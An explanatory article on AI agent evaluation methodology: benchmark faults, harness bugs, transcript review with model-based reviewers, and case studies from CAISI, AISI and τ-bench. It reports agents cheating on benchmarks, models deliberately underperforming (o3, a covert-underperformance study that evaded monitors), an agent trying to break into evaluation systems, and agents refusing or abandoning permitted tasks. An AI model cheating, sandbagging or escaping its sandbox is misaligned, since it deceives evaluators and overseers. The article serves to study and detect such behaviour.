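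Models try to break the rules much more often than they succeed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models on security tasks, found such behaviour in 7.8 to 14.1% of runs by five recent models. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs. These figures can't be compared with CAISI's, which count only successes by mostly older models. The effect on a benchmark score depends on how often a forbidden route turned a failure into a pass. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting each behaviour separately among passes and failures, since shortcuts that appear almost only in failed runs can't have raised the score much.

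One way to find shortcuts is to include tasks that no agent could solve legitimately. A pass on such a task must have come from a shortcut. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. However, a model that cheats when it has no other way to pass may not cheat when a legitimate solution exists.

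CAISI responded to its own findings by changing both its technical setup and its rules. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that its coding tests now run without internet access, while its security tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. The earlier instructions didn't tell agents not to look up Cybench answers. On CVE-Bench they were too strict, banning agents from looking up any additional information about the flaw, even though human researchers would normally study the software's source code. The new rules allow agents to read the source code and state that causing the required effect by another route counts as a failure.

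### "A win is a win"

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so when an agent succeeds by an unexpected route, it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the scaffold or the environment. They are responding to the argument, which they summarise as "a win is a win", that such an agent shouldn't be marked down because it has still shown an ability and users care about results.

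The objection holds for many unexpected approaches. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers didn't anticipate. On one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might disagree, which is a reason to decide what the task is meant to measure before judging whether the solution should pass.

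It helps to check whether the agent could use the same method in real work. A programmer fixing a new bug can read the documentation and ask for help online, but can't look up a fix that doesn't exist yet. An agent that passes SWE-bench tasks by reading later versions of the code has shown some skill at searching, but that skill won't help with a new bug.

The same test applies to Buleandra's nine points. If the defect existed only in the evaluation harness, users of the old model would never encounter it, and the part of the gain that came from avoiding it would not help them. If the product's own database tool had the same defect, the new model would serve them better until someone repaired the tool. Limiting queries may also have other benefits, such as faster replies, but those have to be measured on a working harness.

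### When a score is too low

Faults that lower scores get less attention, perhaps because nobody is surprised when an agent fails. Most of the following examples come from Kirgis and colleagues' collection, and the one about cut-off replies comes from Epoch AI:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Broken or missing tools | Installing missing Python packages improved performance on a security benchmark by 10% |
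| Conflicting instructions | A benchmark asked agents to abstain in some cases, while the scaffold urged them to return as much context as possible |
| Out-of-date answers | Over half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a web-search benchmark, changed within a year |
| Cut-off replies | Some providers ended replies early or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised |
| Deliberate failure | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score on science questions would count against it and decided to answer incorrectly |

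Limits on time, memory or tokens can lower scores too. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which agents' performance on simulated cyberattacks kept rising with the token budget, up to 50 million tokens. A reader can tell whether a low limit matters for a particular agent by counting the transcripts that end in the middle of useful work.

Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) lists refusals among the quality problems found at the AI Security Institute. Some models refused a task outright, and others stopped working on it without explanation. The grader marked both as failures, so the score understated what the models could do. That is a serious error when the goal is to find out whether a model is able to carry out a cyberattack, but a company whose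 agent refuses reasonable requests from customers should count those refusals as failures.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team that runs the leaderboard, explains why Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark rose from 42% to 95%. Changing the scaffold raised it to 78%, and correcting overly strict grading and removing a broken task accounted for the rest. The effect of the scaffold depended on the model, since the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with the new scaffold than with the old one.

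The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. If the three results have a mean m and a standard deviation s, the usual formula for that interval is

m ± 4.97 × s

The formula allows for results that vary from run to run. But some programs gave exactly the same number each time, so s was zero and the interval shrank to a single point. The grader then counted even a tiny difference in the decimals as an error. In Anthropic's example, it rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

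Other tasks had instructions with more than one reasonable interpretation. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight of these tasks by hand and accepted all of them. It removed a ninth task because the paper's data was no longer online. The percentages correspond to 35 passes out of 45 tasks before the corrections and 42 out of 44 afterwards. Eight new passes would have made 43, so either one of the eight answers had already passed or the agent had passed the removed task, which was impossible to reproduce. If it had passed the removed task, that transcript would be worth reading too.

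These errors went unnoticed for a long time because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, so few attempts got far enough to be wrongly rejected. As agents improve, a growing share of the remaining failures may come from the benchmark itself, so checking transcripts at launch isn't enough to explain later models' scores.

The correction also made the leaderboard harder to read. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, the public results page, only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manually validated score, 95.5%. The next agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, has an automatic score of 62.2%. Comparing these two scores would be unfair because nobody has rechecked Sonnet 4.5's rejected answers in the same way. The automatic scores, 77.8% for Opus 4.5 and 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5, are easier to compare because they come from the same grader, although its errors may have lowered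 one score more than the other.

The other error affected HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR uses. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Anthropic describes what is probably the same bug, in which several tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score but the grader required it to *exceed* that score. An agent that stopped at the target, as instructed, failed, while one that kept going could pass. The bug therefore favoured models that followed instructions less closely.

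In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The removals and updates mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to game, and scoring errors. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new set. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

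Those changes don't show the effect of the repairs alone, because the new tasks and random variation also contributed. METR had also switched evaluation harnesses, but measured that effect separately by running five models on the old tasks in both. Two of the five scored significantly higher in the old harness.

### Twelve gains with the same cause

The team now reads the transcripts of the 56 tasks that the new version gained in the first pair of runs. In 12 of them, the old version's search of the bookings database matched more than 1,000 records and the harness returned an empty reply, so the old version concluded that the booking didn't exist. The new version usually makes narrower searches, so it found the booking. In the real product, the same search tool returns long results correctly, so these 12 gains are an artefact of the harness.

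Twelve tasks are three-quarters of the 16-task lead. It is tempting to subtract them, which would leave a lead of 4 tasks, or 1 percentage point. But the team has looked for the fault only in tasks that the new version won. When it searches both versions' transcripts from that pair of runs for the same empty reply, it finds more cases:

| Result | Tasks | Old version failed after an empty reply | New version failed after an empty reply |
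|---|---|---|---|
| New version gained | 56 | 12 | – |
| New version lost | 40 | – | 4 |
| Both failed | 104 | 9 | 3 |

The fault also caused 4 of the new version's 40 losses. Removing the affected tasks from both sides leaves 44 gains and 36 losses, a lead of 8 tasks, which is twice the original lead.

The second answer isn't reliable either, because it assumes that each version would have passed the affected tasks if the search had worked. But when the old version repeated the benchmark with nothing changed, it passed only 200 of the 240 tasks it had passed before. It would probably have failed some of the 12 anyway, so subtracting all of them removes too much. It might also have passed some of the 9 affected tasks that both versions failed, and the subtraction ignores those. The team can't tell from the existing transcripts which error is larger.

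Rerunning only the failed attempts on a repaired harness, while keeping all the passes, would create another bias. In the A/A test, the old version failed 160 tasks the first time, then passed 49 of them the second time without any repair. Rerunning only its failures would therefore raise its score by about 12 points through luck alone.

The team should repair the harness and confirm that a search with more than 1,000 matches now returns its records. It should then run each version five more times on all 400 tasks and calculate the gap from those runs only, which again gives a standard error of about one point. It can't pool the old runs with the new ones because the agents worked under different conditions. The team should also read some of the new transcripts, because an agent that gets further into a task may encounter a fault that no earlier attempt reached.

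Sometimes a rerun is impossible. METR couldn't retest some older models because their developers had withdrawn them. In that case, a team can exclude every task that *could* trigger the fault, for both versions, whether or not they passed it. Here that would mean every task whose natural search matches more than 1,000 records. Because the choice doesn't depend on the results, it doesn't favour either version. The score will cover a narrower set of tasks, and the team should say so in its report.

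### How little a clean sample proves

Suppose the team had instead read 60 transcripts chosen at random and found no fault in any of them. If a share p of all transcripts contains a fault, the probability that all 60 are clean is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so a clean sample of 60 is still compatible with a fault in roughly one transcript in 20. For n transcripts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range is close to

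3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Clean transcripts | Fault rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A fault rate of 5% would affect 20 of the 400 tasks in a run. If all 20 faults turned passes into failures for the old version, they could account for the whole 16-task lead. Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. At the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, a random sample of 60 transcripts would contain no cases about 84% of the time.

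The rule assumes that the reader recognises every fault. If the reader notices only two in three, the limit for 60 clean transcripts rises from 5% to 7.5%. The rule also assumes that the transcripts are independent, so the 60 should come from 60 different tasks, because five attempts at one task may all contain or all lack the same fault.

Transcripts that the team picked because they looked suspicious don't count towards n. They are good for finding faults but can't show how common the faults are. The empty reply accounted for 12 of the 56 gains, or 21%, but it caused a failure in only 28 of the 800 attempts in that pair of runs, or 3.5%. A random sample of 60 attempts would have included none of these failures about one time in eight.

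## Reviewing thousands of transcripts with the help of models

After repairing the harness and running each version five more times, the team has 4,000 new transcripts. At 15 minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours to read. Reading a random sample of 60 would take only 15 hours but could easily miss a rare fault.

Evaluators therefore leave much of the reading to language models. Software sends a model the transcript and a question, such as whether the agent refused the task. The model returns a label, an explanation and the numbers of the messages that support the label, and people check some of the labels. A keyword search costs less to run and works well for standard error messages such as "command not found". But when Dubois and colleagues searched security transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed some clear refusals, because models word their refusals in many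 ways.

### From a question to a label

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this work: decide what the analysis should establish, make sure the record contains what the reviewer needs, check the labels against human labels, and measure how the labels relate to success and failure.

The purpose of the review comes first because it determines which mistakes matter. Someone checking whether a coding agent ever deleted a database can quickly dismiss a false alarm, so the reviewer should flag anything suspicious. Someone estimating how much a behaviour lowers the pass rate needs few false alarms and few misses, since either can distort the estimate.

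The team wants to know how often its agent tells a customer that it has changed a booking when it hasn't, because such claims could fool the LLM judge. It reads a few dozen transcripts and soon finds unclear cases. In one, the agent only promises to make the change. In another, it announces the change too early and then corrects itself. The team therefore turns its question into three conditions:

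1. The agent tells the customer that it has made a specific change.
2. No tool result in the transcript shows that change.
3. The agent doesn't correct the statement before the conversation ends.

Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. With some examples of what counts and what doesn't, they form the reviewer's *rubric*.

Dubois and colleagues advise asking the reviewer to explain its reasoning before giving a label and to cite specific messages, because reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. A reviewer may also continue the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so the prompt should clearly state the reviewer's job. Splitting a long transcript into parts can help because models tend to overlook material in the middle, but the team's third condition requires the whole conversation.

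People who haven't seen the reviewer's labels then label transcripts that the team didn't use while writing the rubric. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it flags. To measure recall, people have to label unflagged transcripts too.

Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 out of 1 for refusals on 400 samples. Refusals are unusually easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied the human labels. After looking at the results, the researchers widened one category to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, then retested the reviewer on the same samples, which were no longer held out.

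### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the team's reviewer flags 90% of the false booking claims and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts. If a share p of all transcripts contains a false claim, then

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

For 4,000 transcripts, this gives:

| Share with a false claim | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
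| 20% | 800 | 720 | 160 | 82% |
| 5% | 200 | 180 | 190 | 49% |
| 1% | 40 | 36 | 198 | 15% |
| 0.3% | 12 | 11 | 199 | 5% |

The bottom row uses the rate at which CAISI found agents solving Cybench tasks with the help of published answers. In that row, 19 out of 20 flags are wrong, although the reviewer labels 95% of all transcripts correctly.

The reviewer is still useful because, at a true rate of 1%, people would find 36 of the 40 cases by reading 234 flagged transcripts instead of all 4,000. But a team that reported the share of transcripts flagged would put the rate at almost 6%.

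The sample that people label can hide this problem. If half of the sample is known cases, the reviewer's measured precision will be about 95%, far above its 15% on the team's transcripts. If half is flagged transcripts and half is unflagged ones, measured precision will be accurate, but recall will look nearly perfect because the sample contains hardly any of the cases the reviewer missed. The team can correct the recall estimate by weighting each half by the number of transcripts it represents.

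Even then, missed cases are hard to count. If 1% of all transcripts are cases, the reviewer leaves four among the 3,766 it doesn't flag. If people read 300 of these unflagged transcripts and find nothing, then by the rule of three, the rate among them could still be as high as 1%. That would be about 38 missed cases, more than the reviewer found. It is more practical to test the reviewer on artificial cases or on ones that people have already identified, though the latter are probably easier to spot.

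### Flags in passes and failures

Finding a behaviour in many failed attempts doesn't show that it caused them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They reviewed part of the record with Docent, a tool that applies a rubric to many transcripts, using GPT-5 as the reviewer. Their main comparison covers 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. An earlier version of the paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), includes these rates:

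| Benchmark | What the reviewer flagged | Share of failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Error in using a tool | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | Error in using a tool | 90% | 84% |
| CORE-Bench | Violation of an instruction | 63% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40% | 11% |
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |

Tool errors were about as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, so they explain little about why agents failed. Kirgis and colleagues cite this work among their evidence that tool errors "account for" more than half of failed tasks on many benchmarks. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, the figures show only that tool errors occurred in the failed attempts.

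Obstacles in the environment, such as a software package that won't install, look more harmful on CORE-Bench, though difficult tasks may also need more packages, in which case some of those attempts would have failed anyway. The much larger difference on AssistantBench comes mostly from the rubric, which flagged an obstacle only if the agent had given no final answer, and an attempt without an answer can hardly succeed.

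To find out whether an obstacle caused a failure, the researchers would have had to save the state of the attempt, remove the obstacle and continue from there. They didn't have the resources to do this at scale.

People checked between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts for each of three rubrics and found precisions of 0.87, 0.94 and 1.00. Even the measured precision of 1.00 is compatible with a true precision of about 0.9. The researchers didn't measure recall, because checking long unflagged transcripts takes much more work.

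The review also found a serious fault in an official τ-bench scaffold, which shows the agent worked examples that included tasks from the test itself. The researchers discarded all their runs with this scaffold, which had cost about $1,000. Neither an A/A test nor a comparison with human raters would have revealed the leak.

Some failures in the transcripts would be far more expensive than others in real use. One agent charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. The benchmark gives that attempt a zero, the same score as an attempt in which the agent gives up.

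### Errors in half of the τ-bench Airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tested their principles on τ-bench Airline, using results from 13 agents, including ones based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their main measure was *pass^5*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five of five independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. It is a strict measure, since an agent that passes a task 90% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. If an agent has passed a task c times in n attempts, the estimate for that task is

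pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the n attempts, and C(c, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the c successful ones. Eight successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 56/252, or 22%. With exactly five attempts, the estimate is 1 if all of them succeeded and 0 otherwise.

The researchers began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these patterns to write a rubric, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied to failed attempts. Under the rubric, the models attributed a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the airline's written policy, had reasonably done what the customer wanted, and had probably failed because of a fault in the task. People then checked every task by hand.

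Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had faults in the database, tools or grading, such as a passenger whose name didn't match the reservation. Removing these 25 tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

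Removing tasks with low scores raises an average whether or not the tasks are faulty. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the removed tasks had contributed only 0.4 of a task, an average pass^5 of 1.6%. Removing the 25 lowest-scoring tasks could not have raised the average above 10.4/25, or 41.6%. The increase was therefore close to the maximum possible, and it would have been just as large if the removed tasks had been fair but very hard.

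The doubling is therefore not evidence that the tasks were broken. The evidence is the specific faults, and an independent check supports many of them. A team at Amazon had already examined the same benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own. Taking their manual list as the reference, the other reviewers compare as follows:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
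|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Both human teams flagged the same 20 tasks. Removing only those would give an average between 33% and 35%, because the 20 tasks contributed at most 0.4 of a task to the original score. So the case for a large correction doesn't depend on the disputed tasks, though the exact figure of 40% does.

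Without the human check, the models would have discarded 33 or 35 tasks. Keeping only the 29 flags on which they agreed wouldn't have helped much, since at least six of those tasks were not on the manual list. Their high recall may also be inflated, because the rubric was developed from the same 50 tasks and people made the final list after the models had produced an initial one.

The 40% also describes performance only on the remaining tasks. Repaired versions of the others could be easier or harder. The rubric considered only failures, so it couldn't reveal tasks that were too easy to pass. The agent that does nothing would score 38% on the original benchmark even by this measure, well above the 20.8% average of the 13 real agents. Some of the tasks this agent passes may still inflate the corrected score.

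Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the remaining tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pressing for an exception to the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. That ratio is imprecise because there were so few tasks, but an airline choosing between the two models would still want to know about the difference.

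### Nine models on 71 security tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) combined several methods in a study of nine models from two developers. AISI refers to the models only as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. Each model attempted each of 71 security tasks ten times with the same simple scaffold, which produced 6,390 transcripts.

Staff first read failed attempts at ten tasks. They then used ordinary code to count messages and tool calls in all the transcripts and to search for key phrases. Finally, they had GPT-4.1 check individual messages in a small subset for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. They had tried giving it whole transcripts, but single messages produced more reliable labels.

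A simple count revealed the most serious fault. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and nearly all the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 usually entered the refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. AISI reported the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts. If B4 refused three attempts in ten at random, it would still have made several real attempts at almost every task, and its score would hardly have changed. But if it refused every attempt at certain tasks, it couldn't have solved them. AISI couldn't say how many more tasks B4 would have solved without the refusals.

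Other models gave up more gradually. On unsolved tasks, 20 to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* also reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to "high".

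AISI only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels and describes its method as rudimentary. This matters more for the shares of messages in which a model seemed to give up than for B4's refusals, which a keyword search and the message counts both confirmed.

### Searching old transcripts for cheating

Cheating is harder to find because it is rare and can take many forms. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the centre searched its stored evaluations. Three models reviewed each transcript using a rubric for that benchmark, the attempt's score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any sign of cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

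CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search. People then rejected the false alarms and refined the rubric. Disagreements among the reviewers helped reveal unclear rules. Telling the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on security puzzles, where the designer may have intended an unusual route to the answer.

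The reviewers separately recorded whether cheating had produced the solution. This was necessary because, as CAISI found, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded.

Where rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests having a model check every attempt and mark violations as failures. That model then becomes part of the grader, so the team would have to check it against human raters as carefully as they checked the judge. If it wrongly rejected 5% of honest passes, a score of 60% would fall to 57%.

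### Objections to reviewing transcripts with models

The reviewing model may be just another unreliable judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This argument is convincing for visible behaviour such as refusals, but less so for questions that need careful judgement, since the models raised many false flags on τ-bench Airline. The reviewing model's errors therefore have to be measured separately for each rubric.

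The check on the reviewer might itself need checking, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues answer that an imperfect signal can still be valuable. In practice, the checking stops when people read a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the reviewer's. The labels remain uncertain, since the two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 airline tasks, but the comparison limits how much a reader has to take on trust from a model.

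Cost is a more practical objection. AISI paid about £300 to check ten statements against each of 90 long transcripts, or about 33 pence per statement per transcript. At that price, checking one statement against each of the team's 4,000 transcripts would cost about £1,300. The team would probably pay less, because AISI's estimate is for failed attempts that had used their full budget of 2.5 million tokens.

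Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than paying for extra runs. That is right when a team wants to know whether the test works. More runs with the leaked τ-bench examples would only have measured a meaningless score more precisely. But the team does need more runs to tell whether a four-point gain is due to chance, however many transcripts it reads.

Transcript review works best together with better benchmark design, which other critics consider the real remedy. They are right that a repaired task is better than a faulty one with a warning attached, and someone who inspected the example file could have found the leak before the first run. But designers can't foresee every shortcut, particularly as agents become more capable. CAISI used what it learned from old transcripts to rewrite its instructions and restrict internet access.

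### What a transcript cannot show

Some developers don't give evaluators a model's full written reasoning, so AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis. Even when the reasoning is available, it may not mention the action in question. Claude Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write at each step, and it rarely wrote any for the steps that AISI classified as cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't solve the problem, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI tested its reviewer on cases people had already identified, but it still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

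A transcript can also omit events outside the harness. In a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, an agent tried to break into the evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. A transcript can show an agent launching such code but may not show what the code then does on someone else's machine.

A transcript that records only a model's name also won't show whether the provider has changed the model behind it. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version but kept the old name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, could by default use a 4-bit copy of a model for one request and an 8-bit copy for the next.

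Deliberately poor work may leave no trace. When OpenAI's o3 deliberately answered science questions incorrectly, evaluators could tell the wrong answers from ordinary mistakes only because it had written down its plan. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

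Comparing a model's scores can sometimes reveal deliberate underperformance that individual transcripts don't. An evaluator can give the model equally difficult tasks under two descriptions of their purpose and repeat them enough times to rule out chance. A lower score under one description would be a reason to suspect that the model is holding back. But the comparison wouldn't detect a model that held back equally under both.
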